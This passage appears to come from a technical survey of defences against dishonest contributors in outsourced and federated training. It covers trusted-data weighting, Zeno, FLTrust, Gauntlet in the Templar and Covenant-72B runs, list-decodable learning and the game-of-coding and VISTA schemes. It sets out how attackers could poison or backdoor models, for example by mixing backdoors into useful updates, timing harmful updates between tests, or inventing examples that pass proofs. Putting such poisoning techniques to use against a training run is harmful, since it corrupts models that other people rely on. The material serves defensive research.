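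### Weighting sources by their distance from a trusted sample

The outsourcer can test each update on trusted data, a small dataset that it collected itself. This provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the contributors say about one another.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, studied an outsourcer that has a trusted sample and receives larger datasets from many untrusted sources. They measure the discrepancy between source i and the trusted data by

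d_i = the largest value of |L_i(h) − L_T(h)| over all models h

where L_i(h) is the average loss of model h on the source's data, L_T(h) is its average loss on the trusted data, and h ranges over all the models that the outsourcer might train. If some model does well on one dataset and badly on the other, the discrepancy is large. For yes-or-no questions, the outsourcer can estimate it by reversing the labels in one dataset, merging the two and training a model on the result.

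The outsourcer then trains on all the sources, giving source i the weight α_i. The weights add up to 1. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the trained model on the task exceeds that of the best possible model by at most

4 Σ α_i R_i + 2 Σ α_i d_i + 6M √(ln(4/δ)/2) × √(Σ α_i²/m_i)

Here d_i is the true discrepancy, m_i is the number of examples from source i, M is the largest possible loss, and R_i measures how easily the models can fit random noise. R_i should be similar for all sources, so the outsourcer ignores it and chooses the weights that minimise

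Σ α_i d_i + λ √(Σ α_i²/m_i)

using its estimates of the discrepancies. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours spreading the weight over as many examples as possible. The constant λ sets the balance, and the outsourcer picks it by testing several values on the trusted data.

Suppose there are 100 trusted examples and one outside source with another 100, and λ is 1. If the outside source has a discrepancy of zero, it gets half the weight. At 0.05 it gets 31%, and at 0.1 or above it gets nothing. A larger source would get more weight below 0.1 but would still get nothing at 0.1, because the cut-off depends only on the number of trusted examples.

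In one experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews of a product, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of 956 other products. Its average error rate across all the products was 28.9%. Training on the trusted reviews alone gave 30.1%, pooling all the reviews gave 31.2%, and taking the geometric or coordinate-wise median of separately trained models gave 32.9%.

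The gains were clearer with corrupted data. The experiment used one trusted group of 500 animal photographs and 59 outside groups of the same size, some of which were damaged in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. Testing 85 attributes with each kind of damage gave 510 comparisons. When 50 of the 59 outside groups were corrupt, the weighted method clearly beat training on the trusted group alone in 442 comparisons and tied in the other 68. It beat the geometric median in 504. When all 59 were corrupt, it tied with training on the trusted group alone in every comparison. So the method doesn't need most contributors to be honest, and if every source is bad, the outsourcer still gets roughly the model it could have trained alone.

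None of these sources was trying to evade the test. A source that put a backdoor trigger and a false label on 1% of its examples would raise its discrepancy by only about 0.01, less than the random variation in a sample of a few hundred. The theorem wouldn't rule out such a backdoor either, because it limits the average loss on ordinary inputs, where the trigger hardly ever appears.

### Zeno and FLTrust

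Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta introduced in 2018, brought trusted data to the combining of updates. In every round, the server tries out each update u on a small batch of trusted examples and gives it the score

L(w) − L(w − ηu) − ρ‖u‖²

The first two terms measure how much the loss falls when the server applies the update, and the last term penalizes the update's size. The server drops the f̂ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

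Suppose a parameter w is 0 and the loss on trusted data is (w − 1)²/2. A change of +1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0, while a change of +10 raises it to 40.5. The server can therefore identify the better change even if five of seven contributors send +10. It still has to choose f̂, but f̂ can now be more than half the number of contributors.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, removed the need for f̂. Their server trains on its own trusted data in each round, just as a client would, and obtains an update g_0. It then gives each client's update g_i a trust score

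TS_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g_0))

where the cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

g = Σ TS_i × (‖g_0‖/‖g_i‖) × g_i / Σ TS_i

Suppose a model has two parameters, the server's update is (1, 0), and three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (3, 4) and (−20, 0). Their trust scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The server shortens (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), ignores the third client, and averages the other two updates, weighted by trust score, to get (0.71, 0.69).

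Cao and colleagues also tested versions with one part changed, on handwritten digits with 20 of 100 clients malicious. The full method had an error rate of 5% or 6% under every attack tested. When they let negative cosines count, the error was 28% without any attack and at least 90% with one. Without the rescaling, an attack that sent very large backdoored updates raised the error to 94%. When the average included the server's own update, the error was also 94% under an attack designed for FLTrust. Training on the server's 100 examples alone gave an error of 21%, so the clients' data reduced the error considerably.

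The attack designed against FLTrust assumed that the attacker could see the whole system. On small colour photographs, again with 20% of clients malicious, it raised FLTrust's error to 20%, compared with 16% for plain averaging with no attack. Under the same attack, the error was 58% for Krum, 69% for the trimmed mean and 82% for the median. On digits, FLTrust kept its error at 4% even with 60% of clients malicious. Backdoors succeeded at most 3% of the time, but in those tests the attacker enlarged its updates, which FLTrust cancels by rescaling them. A patient attacker whose updates are mostly useful would be a harder test.

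### How much trusted data, and how representative

In these experiments, 100 to 500 trusted examples were enough. The theory asks for far more. Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust's final error stays bounded with any number of malicious clients, for losses with a single well-defined minimum and trusted data from the same source as the clients' data. The bound is proportional to

√(2/m) × √(d ln 6 + ln(3/δ))

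where m is the number of trusted examples and d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters and 100 examples this comes to about 190, and bringing it down to 1 would take about 3.6 million examples. For large models, then, the case for small trusted datasets is experimental.

The number of trusted examples an outsourcer needs also depends on how small a difference it wants to detect. Suppose a typical honest update lowers the average loss by 0.001, while the change on individual examples varies by about 0.05 around that average. The outsourcer then needs roughly (2 × 0.05/0.001)², or 10,000, examples to be about 95% sure that the improvement isn't due to chance. It needs far fewer to detect a grossly harmful update.

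Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help if the sample leaves something out. If a trusted set of handwritten digits contains no nines, a client with only nines may send an update that points away from the server's update, get a trust score of zero and have no influence. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a category, a random sample needs about 3/q examples, where q is the category's share of the data, or about 300 for a category that makes up 1% of the data. A random sample of 100 examples, FLTrust's default, would miss that category 37% of the time.

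Convenient samples are often unrepresentative. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create a trusted dataset for predicting the next word. Those employees probably don't write like Google's users in general. Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust works well as long as the trusted data don't differ too much from the overall data. The outsourcer should also keep the test examples secret or draw new ones each round, because a contributor who knows them can train on them.

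Testing updates on trusted data is much easier in a split job than in federated learning. An outsourcer that supplies the training data can use any of it as trusted data, so it should have little trouble assembling a set that is large and representative enough. In federated learning, privacy protections may also hide the individual updates that the server would need to test.

### Gauntlet

Lidin and colleagues used this advantage in Gauntlet, the scoring system behind the open training run of 2025. The run took place on Bittensor as a project called Templar and was, as far as they knew, the first to pretrain a language model with no control over who joined. A validator scores contributors, and the scores determine whose updates are added to the model and how much each contributor earns.

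The main test resembles Zeno's. The validator computes

LossScore = L(w, D) − L(w − βΔ, D)

where Δ is the contributor's update and D is a random sample of the training data. The step size β is smaller than the one used in training, because a single update is noisier than an average of many, and a large step would often raise the loss even when the update is good.

These tests take time, so the validator ran them on only five contributors per round. Scores varied a lot between rounds, even for a contributor that did the same thing each time, but the order of contributors within a round was much more stable. Gauntlet therefore ranks the five and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that combines the results of many matches. This way, a contributor's long-term rating can be quite accurate even though the validator seldom tests that contributor.

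A second test is meant to catch copied and duplicate updates. Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own portion of data for the round. The validator measures how much the update lowers the loss on that portion and on random data, and keeps a running score

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

An update usually helps most on the data that produced it, so honest contributors build up a positive μ. A copied update comes from another contributor's data and does no better on the copier's portion than on random data, so its signs average to about zero. The test uses only the sign, so a contributor could perhaps pass by adding a little of its own training to a copy.

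Quick checks cover many more contributors, including everyone whose updates are currently in use. The validator checks that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the contributor's parameters with its own. Each round moves every parameter up or down by the same fixed amount, so the average difference divided by that amount shows roughly how many rounds out of date the contributor is. A contributor more than three rounds out of date fails the check. Every failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so eight failures in a row reduce it to about a tenth of its value.

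The final score is μ times the OpenSkill rating. Pay is proportional to the square of a contributor's lead over the lowest score. This discourages Sybil attacks because, if scores grew in proportion to computing power, someone with ten processors would earn ten times as much with one strong account as with ten weak ones. The 15 best contributors get equal weight in the model's update, and the others get none.

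Templar trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. It scored about as well as a model that the team trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both got 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The Templar model got 71.4% on questions about the physical world and 59.2% on easy science questions, compared with 71.9% and 58.9% for the conventional model. Templar's contributors could process as much data as they liked, so its model may have used more. Lidin and colleagues estimate that it used 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

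*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another Bittensor project, which uses replay audits. A validator picks a contributor at random, without telling it, reruns part of its work and checks that the results nearly match. Pay depends on how much a contributor processes. This gives contributors no reason to look for better methods, which Gauntlet was meant to encourage them to do.

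### Covenant-72B

The team, now called Covenant AI, used an adapted Gauntlet for its 72-billion-parameter model. The adapted version penalized copying more harshly by giving a negative score to any contributor whose update helped more on random data than on the contributor's assigned data. It also scaled updates relative to their median length and accepted at most 20 per round.

Lidin and colleagues report that, on average, 24.4 contributors submitted an update in each round and 16.9 of those updates were used. They counted at least 70 different participants over the whole run. The unused submissions include weak ones, suspected copies and reserves kept in case someone dropped out, so their number isn't a count of attacks.

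They compared the model with two that other teams had trained in ordinary data centres. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent when the prompt contained no examples.

| Test | Covenant-72B (1.1 trillion tokens) | K2, 65 billion parameters (1.4 trillion tokens) | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters (2 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
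| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

This is a respectable result for open participation, although Llama 2 dates from 2023. Templar was the largest active network of its kind, with about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

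Gauntlet still requires trust in whoever runs the tests. In the 2025 run, several validators scored contributors, but the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of 15. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of nearly two years of the network's data, found that stake strongly predicted earnings, while performance predicted them only weakly. It recommended capping stakes to make a takeover harder.

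Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, soon after the Covenant-72B run, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). It accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over a supposedly decentralised network and of suspending payments to its projects. Steeves denied being able to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

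### Gaming in live runs and what a controlled attack would add

Contributors tried to game the system. Bittensor's *τemplar* lists copying and a simple reputation attack, in which contributors worked well until they had a high score, then switched off their machines and kept benefiting from the score. One Christmas Day, somebody disrupted the whole project by sending updates with very large values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. Fixed-length updates directly address that attack. Lidin and colleagues list two remaining risks in the 2025 design: malice that the scores don't detect, and a single bad update that arrives before the contributor's score has fallen.

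The gaming continued after the 72-billion-parameter run, when the team started a contest called Crusades to reward better training methods. Participants "broke" the first version within a day, by the developers' own account in TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*. Under the later rules, the best entry received about 5% of the usual rewards and nobody received anything if the organisers detected an exploit, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*

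The two training runs are good evidence that paid strangers can train a useful model together, and that Gauntlet can handle the laziness and error that real money attracts. They are much weaker evidence about sabotage, because nobody knows how many contributors were hostile or what they tried. From the outside, a run in which the defence stopped saboteurs looks the same as one that no saboteur joined. Benchmark scores also wouldn't reveal a backdoor. Lidin and colleagues ran simulations for the 2025 paper, but none of the simulated contributors was an attacker. One was ordinary, one used twice the data, and one had fallen three rounds behind.

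In a controlled attack, the experimenter would choose the number of saboteurs and compare the result with a run that had none. For Gauntlet, a good experiment would include a contributor that trains honestly on its assigned data, reaches the top 15 and then mixes a backdoor into its otherwise useful updates. Another saboteur could send harmful updates between loss tests. With 50 contributors and five loss tests per round, it would submit nine harmful updates on average before its first test, each with one-fifteenth of the weight.

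*Hail to the Thief* (2026) reports this kind of experiment for a different form of open training, reinforcement learning in which participants share text written by their models and train on one another's. Malicious participants could poison honest models on mathematics and coding tasks with a success rate of up to 100% in as few as 50 rounds. Two defences, one that checks how probable each text is under the model and one that has a language model judge it, stopped every attack except one that sent correct but needlessly long answers.

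## When dishonest contributors may be the majority

An outsourcer that can only compare updates with one another is safe only while fewer than half of its contributors are dishonest, and an open project often can't be sure of that. To get past this limit, the outsourcer can narrow the possible answers to a short list and use a little trusted data to pick one. Or it can pay contributors only when their results agree, so that a dishonest contributor who wants the money has to keep its errors small.

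### A short list of answers

Suppose 20 of 100 contributors are honest, so the honest share α is 0.2. The contributors form five groups of 20, which propose changing one parameter by about −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. Any group could be the honest one, so the server can't safely pick a single value. But it can list all five and know that one of them is about right.

The list has to contain about 1/α candidates. In this example, a list of fewer than five would miss the true value in at least one of the five cases. More than five are unnecessary, because a value is plausible only if 20 contributors sent something close to it, and five separate groups of 20 include all the contributors. Balcan and colleagues introduced this approach, called list-decodable learning, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed it in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). The paper also proposes using a few verified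 examples to choose among the candidates.

Choosing from a list takes much less trusted data than finding the answer from scratch. Suppose each trusted example gives an estimate of the right change that is typically off by 10. The average of 16 such estimates is typically off by 2.5, so it lies closest to the right candidate about 95% of the time. If individual honest updates vary by about 1, the average of the 20 honest ones is off by about 0.2, so an outsourcer who picks the right candidate gets that error instead of 2.5. The advantage grows with the size of the model. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that this method can give useful guarantees with far fewer trusted examples than the model has parameters.

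*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) applies the same idea to buying labels. It shows that the buyer can learn certain simple classifiers even if most of the workers are adversarial and the others make random mistakes.

The candidates may be inaccurate, because liars don't have to form neat groups. Suppose the honest updates cover a range of 2, and the liars fill in the rest so that all 100 updates run evenly from 0 to 10. Every stretch of length 2 then contains 20 contributors, so the honest group could be centred anywhere from 1 to 9. If the candidates are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, even the nearest can miss the true centre by 1, and trusted data can't do better than pick that one. Listing every whole number from 1 to 9 would halve the largest error. Earlier methods produced only rough lists, so the answers chosen from them were also rough. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*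 studies how accurate such lists can be.

If the server kept all five candidates in every round of training, it would have almost ten million possible models after ten rounds. It therefore has to choose among the candidates in each round, or have contributors train complete models and choose once at the end. Either way, trusted data may not reveal which candidates contain a backdoor.

The outsourcer also needs an estimate of α that isn't too high. If an attacker registers another 900 accounts, the honest share falls to 2% and the list grows to about 50 candidates. Choosing among 50 takes only somewhat more trusted data than choosing among five. But an outsourcer that still assumed 20% would look for groups of 200 accounts and could miss the 20 honest contributors.

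### Paying only for agreement

An outsourcer with no trusted data can try to influence what dishonest contributors do. Suppose it gives the same calculation to two contributors, one honest and one not. If their answers are far apart, it can't tell which to believe, so the safe choice is to reject both. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble can force a rejection every time. But an attacker who wants to be paid loses its payment when the answers are rejected, as Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024) point out in *Game of Coding*. They model the situation as a game with four steps.

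1. The outsourcer announces a threshold η.
2. The attacker sees the threshold and decides how to distort its report.
3. Everyone reports. An honest report may be off by up to Δ, because of rounding or approximation, for example.
4. If the highest and lowest reports differ by at most ηΔ, the outsourcer pays everyone and uses the midpoint between those two reports. Otherwise it discards all the reports and pays nobody.

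Suppose an honest report can be off by at most Δ = 1, with every error from −1 to 1 equally likely. Two honest reports can then differ by 2Δ, so the threshold has to be at least 2. Suppose it is 4. The attacker knows the true answer but not the honest report, so it can't be sure how far from the true answer its own report can be before the two reports differ by more than the threshold.

| Attacker reports the true value plus | Chance of acceptance | Mean squared error if accepted |
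|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.1 |
| 4.5 | 25% | 6.9 |
| 5 or more | 0% | – |

Whatever the attacker's motives, an accepted answer can't be off by more than (η/2 + 1)Δ, or 3 in this example, because the midpoint is within ηΔ/2 of every report, and one of those reports is honest and within Δ of the truth. This protection needs only one honest contributor. Payment matters because it gives the attacker a reason to let the outsourcer accept an answer.

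Each side has a utility, a number that measures how much it likes an outcome. The outsourcer's utility rises with the chance of acceptance and falls with the error. The attacker's rises with both. For thresholds of at least 8/3 and evenly spread honest errors, the largest mean squared error that an attacker can cause while keeping its chance of acceptance at q is

Δ² × [(η + 2 − 2q)³ − (η + 2 − 4q)³] / (24q)

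For each threshold, the outsourcer uses this curve to work out which q the attacker would choose. It then announces the threshold that gives it the best outcome.

In one example, with Δ = 1, the attacker's utility is log(error) + ¾ log(acceptance) and the outsourcer's is 25 × acceptance − error, where error is mean squared error. The outsourcer's best threshold is 6.75, at which it accepts 81% of the time with an error of 10.07. At the strictest threshold, 2, it would accept only 37% of the time, but the error would be 2.10. The outsourcer therefore gives up a lot of accuracy to get answers more often. An honest contributor working alone would have an error of 0.33.

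The game doesn't always have a useful outcome. In another of their examples, the attacker still gets some benefit when the outsourcer rejects everything, and the outsourcer cares more about accuracy. The best threshold is then 2, and the outsourcer never accepts anything.

### Why extra accounts don't increase the error

In a sequel from the same year, also titled *Game of Coding*, the same three researchers prove that an attacker gains nothing by adding accounts. As long as one contributor is honest, the best threshold and both sides' utilities are the same whether there is one dishonest contributor or any larger number.

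Only the highest and lowest reports affect the result. Suppose the honest report is 10 and a liar reports 13. The midpoint is 11.5, and it stays 11.5 if 98 more accounts report 13. The average of all 100 reports would be 12.97, and the median would be 13. Supplying both the highest and the lowest report doesn't help the attacker either, because the low one pulls the midpoint back down. In the proof, every dishonest account copies the dishonest report furthest from the truth. This never makes rejection more likely or the error smaller, so the attacker gains nothing from having more than one account.

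The theorem doesn't include the outsourcer's payments to contributors. If the outsourcer pays each account $1, an attacker with 99 accounts collects $99 for one false calculation. The outsourcer could instead divide a fixed sum among the accounts, but then the honest contributor would earn almost nothing and might leave.

Adding honest contributors doesn't always help either. The outsourcer sets its threshold for the worst case, in which only one contributor is honest, but the attacker may know the real number and adjust to it. In a 2026 tutorial, also titled *Game of Coding*, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali describe two examples of adding honest contributors, and the outsourcer did better in one and worse in the other.

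### Changing the threshold during training

VISTA, which Akbari Nodehi and colleagues published in May 2026, extends the game from one calculation to a whole training run. In each round, the outsourcer sends out the model and a threshold, and every contributor returns a gradient for it. If every pair of gradients is close enough, the outsourcer combines them and takes a training step. Otherwise, the model stays unchanged.

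A loose threshold lets training move more often but admits larger errors. If p is the chance of acceptance and σ² is the mean squared error of an accepted gradient, the loss falls in an average round by at least

p × [B(1 − ℓB/2) × G² − (ℓB²/2) × σ²]

where B is the learning rate, G is the length of the true gradient, and ℓ limits how fast the gradient can change as the model moves.

Early in training, when G² might be 100, the formula with B = 0.5 and ℓ = 1 guarantees that the loss falls by an average of 29 under the loose threshold from the earlier example and 14 under the strict one. Near the end, when G² is 2, the strict threshold still guarantees an average fall of 0.18, but the loose one gives −0.41, so the loss may rise. A fixed threshold is therefore either too strict early on or too loose later.

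VISTA sets the threshold so that the expected error is proportional to the square of the gradient's length:

σ² = c × G²

The outsourcer chooses the constant c, and the threshold has to stay between 2 and a fixed maximum. As training approaches a good solution, the gradient shrinks and the threshold tightens. The outsourcer has to announce the threshold before it sees the new gradient, so it estimates G from a running average of the gradients it accepted earlier.

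The learning rate stays constant until the threshold reaches 2. After that, the outsourcer can't reduce the error further by tightening the threshold, so it takes smaller steps. The learning rate becomes b₀/√(τ + 1), where b₀ is the starting rate and τ is the number of steps already accepted at the strictest threshold.

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the smallest expected value of G² in any round so far is at most

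[2(L₀ − L\*) + ℓσ²_min b₀²(1 + ln(T + 1))] / [2p_min b₀(√(T + 2) − 1)]

where L₀ is the starting loss, L\* is a lower limit on the loss, σ²_min is the error at the strictest threshold, and p_min is the lowest chance of acceptance. The bound shrinks in proportion to ln T/√T, about as fast as for ordinary training with noisy gradients. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million makes ln T/√T about 6.7 times smaller.

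The proof depends on the error never exceeding c times G² while the threshold is above 2. If b₀ is small enough, each accepted step then lowers the loss on average. Errors start to add up only at the strictest threshold, where the shrinking steps limit their total effect to the order of ln T. The theorem assumes the outsourcer knows the exact length of the gradient, whereas the practical version uses the running average. The theorem also requires p_min to be above zero. If the outsourcer accepts only 1% of rounds, the bound is a hundred times larger than if it accepted all of them, and if it accepts none, there is no bound.

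### What the experiments tested

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues compared VISTA with fixed thresholds on two simple mathematical functions and two image classifiers. One classifier was LeNet, which has about 24,000 parameters and was trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). The other was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million and was trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They ran each classifier 16 times, for 5,000 rounds each time. Looser fixed thresholds generally lowered the loss faster at first, and stricter ones did better later. VISTA did best overall in all four tests.

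The result wasn't very sensitive to c. On the one-dimensional function, values of 0.1, 1 and 10 all worked well. With c = 0.01, the threshold dropped to its minimum almost immediately, and training was very slow because the outsourcer rejected most rounds.

These experiments show that changing the threshold helps, but they are weaker evidence of how well VISTA would protect a real training run. Both classifiers were trained with one honest and one dishonest contributor. Only the one-dimensional test had a dishonest majority, with up to nine dishonest contributors out of ten. Nobody had yet worked out the attacker's best strategy for gradients with many parameters and more than two contributors. The classifier results cover only training loss, and the comparison is with fixed thresholds rather than with training without an attack.

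The researchers also chose the attacker's utility function, log(error) + λ log(acceptance). They set λ to 0.0003 for the digits and 0.00001 for the photographs to create a meaningful trade-off. This utility is minus infinity when acceptance is zero, so such an attacker would never choose to block every round.

### Attackers who plan ahead

The convergence theorem assumes that the errors in accepted gradients average to zero. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues justify this by assuming that the attacker plans only one round at a time, since earlier work found that such an attacker's best strategy is symmetric, with errors equally likely in either direction. They leave attackers who push steadily in one direction to future work.

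But even an attacker who plans one round at a time loses nothing by pushing its errors in one direction. The original *Game of Coding* paper proves that if the outsourcer uses the midpoint, making one-sided errors symmetric changes neither the chance of acceptance nor the mean squared error.

Suppose the loss is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, Δ is 1, and the threshold is at its strictest. In every round, the attacker reports the true gradient plus 1. The outsourcer always accepts, because the honest report is never more than 2 away from the attacker's. The midpoint is too high by 0.5 on average, so training settles around w = −0.5 instead of 0, and more rounds don't help. If the attacker had added or subtracted 1 at random, its errors would have cancelled out over time. The harm is limited, since an accepted gradient can't be off by more than 2Δ at this threshold. If honest reports nearly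 match, the harm will be small, though the error may still be enough for a backdoor.

VISTA also assumes that the relation between threshold and error is known, although that relation depends on what the attacker wants. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) drops this assumption for single calculations. The outsourcer tries a range of thresholds, counts how often it accepts at each, and uses the known curve to infer the error. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) also counts the losses the outsourcer suffers while learning. An attacker who plans ahead could mislead this process, for example by causing rejections whenever the threshold is strict, until the outsourcer settles on a loose one. The 2026 tutorial lists defending against such an attacker as an open problem.

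The harm an attacker can do also depends on what it can see. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) prove in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* that an attacker gains nothing in a single round by tailoring its errors to the true answer, because acceptance and the error of the midpoint depend only on how far each report is from the truth. They assume, however, that the attacker can't see the honest errors. If it could read the honest report first, it could place its own exactly at the edge of the permitted range. With a threshold of 4, the outsourcer would then always accept, and the mean squared error would be 6.3 instead of the 2.3 in the table. Contributors should therefore all commit to their reports before anyone reveals one.

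### Saboteurs who don't want the money

The game gives little protection against an attacker whose reward comes from elsewhere. A competitor that gains $1,000 from each day of delay won't mind losing $50 in payments. If it sends just one absurd gradient per round, the outsourcer will reject every round and the model will never change. It could also cooperate for most of the run and start blocking near the end, when the outsourcer has spent most of its budget.

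Requiring everyone to agree gives each contributor a veto. One saboteur among 100 contributors can stop VISTA but would barely change the median. VISTA is therefore a poor choice when most contributors are honest but a few may be hostile. Dividing the contributors into small groups would limit each veto to one group, but a group with no honest member could then get any result accepted.

The outsourcer could make blocking more expensive by taking a deposit from every contributor and keeping the deposits after a rejection. But it doesn't know who caused the disagreement, so honest contributors would lose theirs too. If it holds the data, it could recompute the disputed gradient and expel only the culprit, but a saboteur with many accounts can keep coming back.

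If the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, refereed delegation is a better choice than the game of coding, since it also needs only one honest provider and doesn't depend on the others' motives. The game of coding suits jobs in which honest answers differ slightly and the outsourcer can't check them itself but has good reason to think that dishonest contributors are motivated by money.

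## What changes when the data stay with the clients

Replay audits and refereed delegation work because someone else can repeat the contributor's computation. In federated learning, nobody else has the data, and the server can't inspect the training either (*A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, 2023). One hospital can't redo another's training step without the other's patient records, and sharing those records would defeat the purpose of federated learning. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) points out that schemes with duplicated gradients, such as DRACO, cope well with differing data, but only if the server holds the whole training set. A group of hospitals could let an accredited auditor replay steps on their premises, but this requires a contract with each hospital and won't work for a million phones.

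Paying for agreement doesn't work well when clients keep their data either. The game of coding assumes that honest reports differ only by a small, known amount, such as a rounding error. Honest clients with different data can differ by much more, and a threshold loose enough to accept them all would also accept equally large lies.

A cryptographic proof still works, because nobody else has to see the data. But it covers only the training, and a client that invents its data can do as much harm as one that invents its update. Take a linear model that predicts w·x and has the loss (w·x − y)²/2. Its gradient on a single example is

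(w·x − y)x

A client that wants to send a harmful vector U can invent the example x = U, y = w·U − 1. Then w·x − y equals 1, so the correct gradient is exactly U and the proof is valid. Making clients commit to their data once, before the first round, blocks this trick, because w keeps changing and the invented example would have to change with it. Limiting the values of x and y also helps. Neither measure stops a client from committing to real images with false labels. Protected hardware has the same weakness unless it also controls the camera or sensor that collects the data.

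Zeno and FLTrust, which test updates on trusted data, can still be used if the server has suitable data and is allowed to inspect individual updates. Chen and colleagues note that the first condition can raise a privacy concern, because a sample that represents the clients well may resemble their private records. A server for a group of hospitals, for example, would need its own patient records.

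The median, the trimmed mean and the other agreement-based rules need only the updates, so they run unchanged. They become less accurate, though, because they treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty, and honest clients' updates can now differ because their data differ.

### The error that more training can't remove

Let g_i be the gradient that honest client i computes on all its data, ḡ the average of these gradients, and h the number of honest clients. The usual measure of heterogeneity is the smallest number G for which

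(1/h) Σ ‖g_i − ḡ‖² ≤ G²

at every setting of the model's parameters.

An aggregation rule with coefficient κ returns a vector whose squared distance from ḡ is at most κ times the spread on the left, so at most κG². The model stops changing when the rule returns zero. At that point the squared length of ḡ may still be as large as κG², so the honest clients' average loss could still fall. Running more rounds doesn't help, because the server keeps receiving the same gradients and the rule keeps returning zero.

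A small example shows that this can happen. Five hospitals train a model with one parameter, w. Hospital i has the loss (w − a_i)²/2, which is lowest at w = a_i, and its gradient is w − a_i. For four of the hospitals, a_i is 0. The fifth treats patients with a rare disease, and its a_i is 1. The average loss over all five is lowest at w = 0.2. The variance of the gradients is (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²)/5 = 0.16 at every w, so G² is 0.16.

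Suppose instead that the fifth hospital is an attacker with no such patients, which computes its gradients as if its a_i were 1. The right answer is then 0. The server receives the same five numbers in every round as before, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. To protect against one liar, it has to settle at 0, because the four hospitals that agree perfectly may be the only honest ones. If the fifth hospital is in fact honest, the average gradient at w = 0 is −0.2, and its square is 0.04. This equals κG² with κ = 1/4, the lowest κ possible when the server allows for one liar and there are none.

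The server could compromise by moving halfway towards the average, to 0.1, and be off by only 0.1 in either case. But if an attacker then claimed that its a_i was 1,000, the same rule would move the server to 100. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no method avoids the problem. For a dishonest share δ, there are always cases in which the squared gradient stays at the order of δG² or above. Wang and colleagues quote a version with a constant, δG²/4, which comes to 0.008 in the example.

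The five gradients contain no random noise. They differ because the hospitals' patients differ, and averaging over more rounds doesn't reduce that difference. Larger batches and momentum, which helped against noise, therefore don't help here.

The damage is also uneven. Moving from 0.2 to 0 lowers the loss of each of the four ordinary hospitals from 0.02 to 0 and raises the fifth hospital's from 0.32 to 0.5. The average over all five rises only from 0.08 to 0.1, so a server that monitored the average might not detect the much larger increase at the fifth hospital.

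### When a larger model helps

The five hospitals conflict because one parameter has to serve two kinds of patient. A model with more parameters could learn to handle the two kinds differently, and every hospital's gradient could then reach zero at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that in this situation training can reach the true optimum despite dishonest clients. As the model improves, the honest clients' gradients all shrink, and any attack becomes easier to detect. Karimireddy and colleagues also argue that large modern networks usually have enough parameters for this.

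Their result has a condition, though, which depends on how much the clients disagree along the way. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) uses a measure of heterogeneity that lets the spread grow with the average gradient:

(1/h) Σ ‖g_i − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

With this measure, the share of dishonest clients that a rule can withstand falls from one half to 1/(2 + B²), which is a third for B = 1 and a sixth for B = 2. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) describes this limit as tight. The remaining error can also be larger. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) shows that it can be of the order of κG²/(1 − κB²), which is twice κG² when κB² is 0.5.

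The limit is lower when a feature is rare among the honest clients. Suppose the model has learned everything except one feature, which appears only in the data of k of the h honest clients. Those k clients all send the gradient g for that feature, and the others send zero. The average is kg/h, and the spread divided by the squared average is (h − k)/k, so B² is at least that large. The limit, 1/(2 + B²), is therefore at most k/(h + k). If f clients are dishonest, their share is f/(h + f), which is below the limit only if f is smaller than k.

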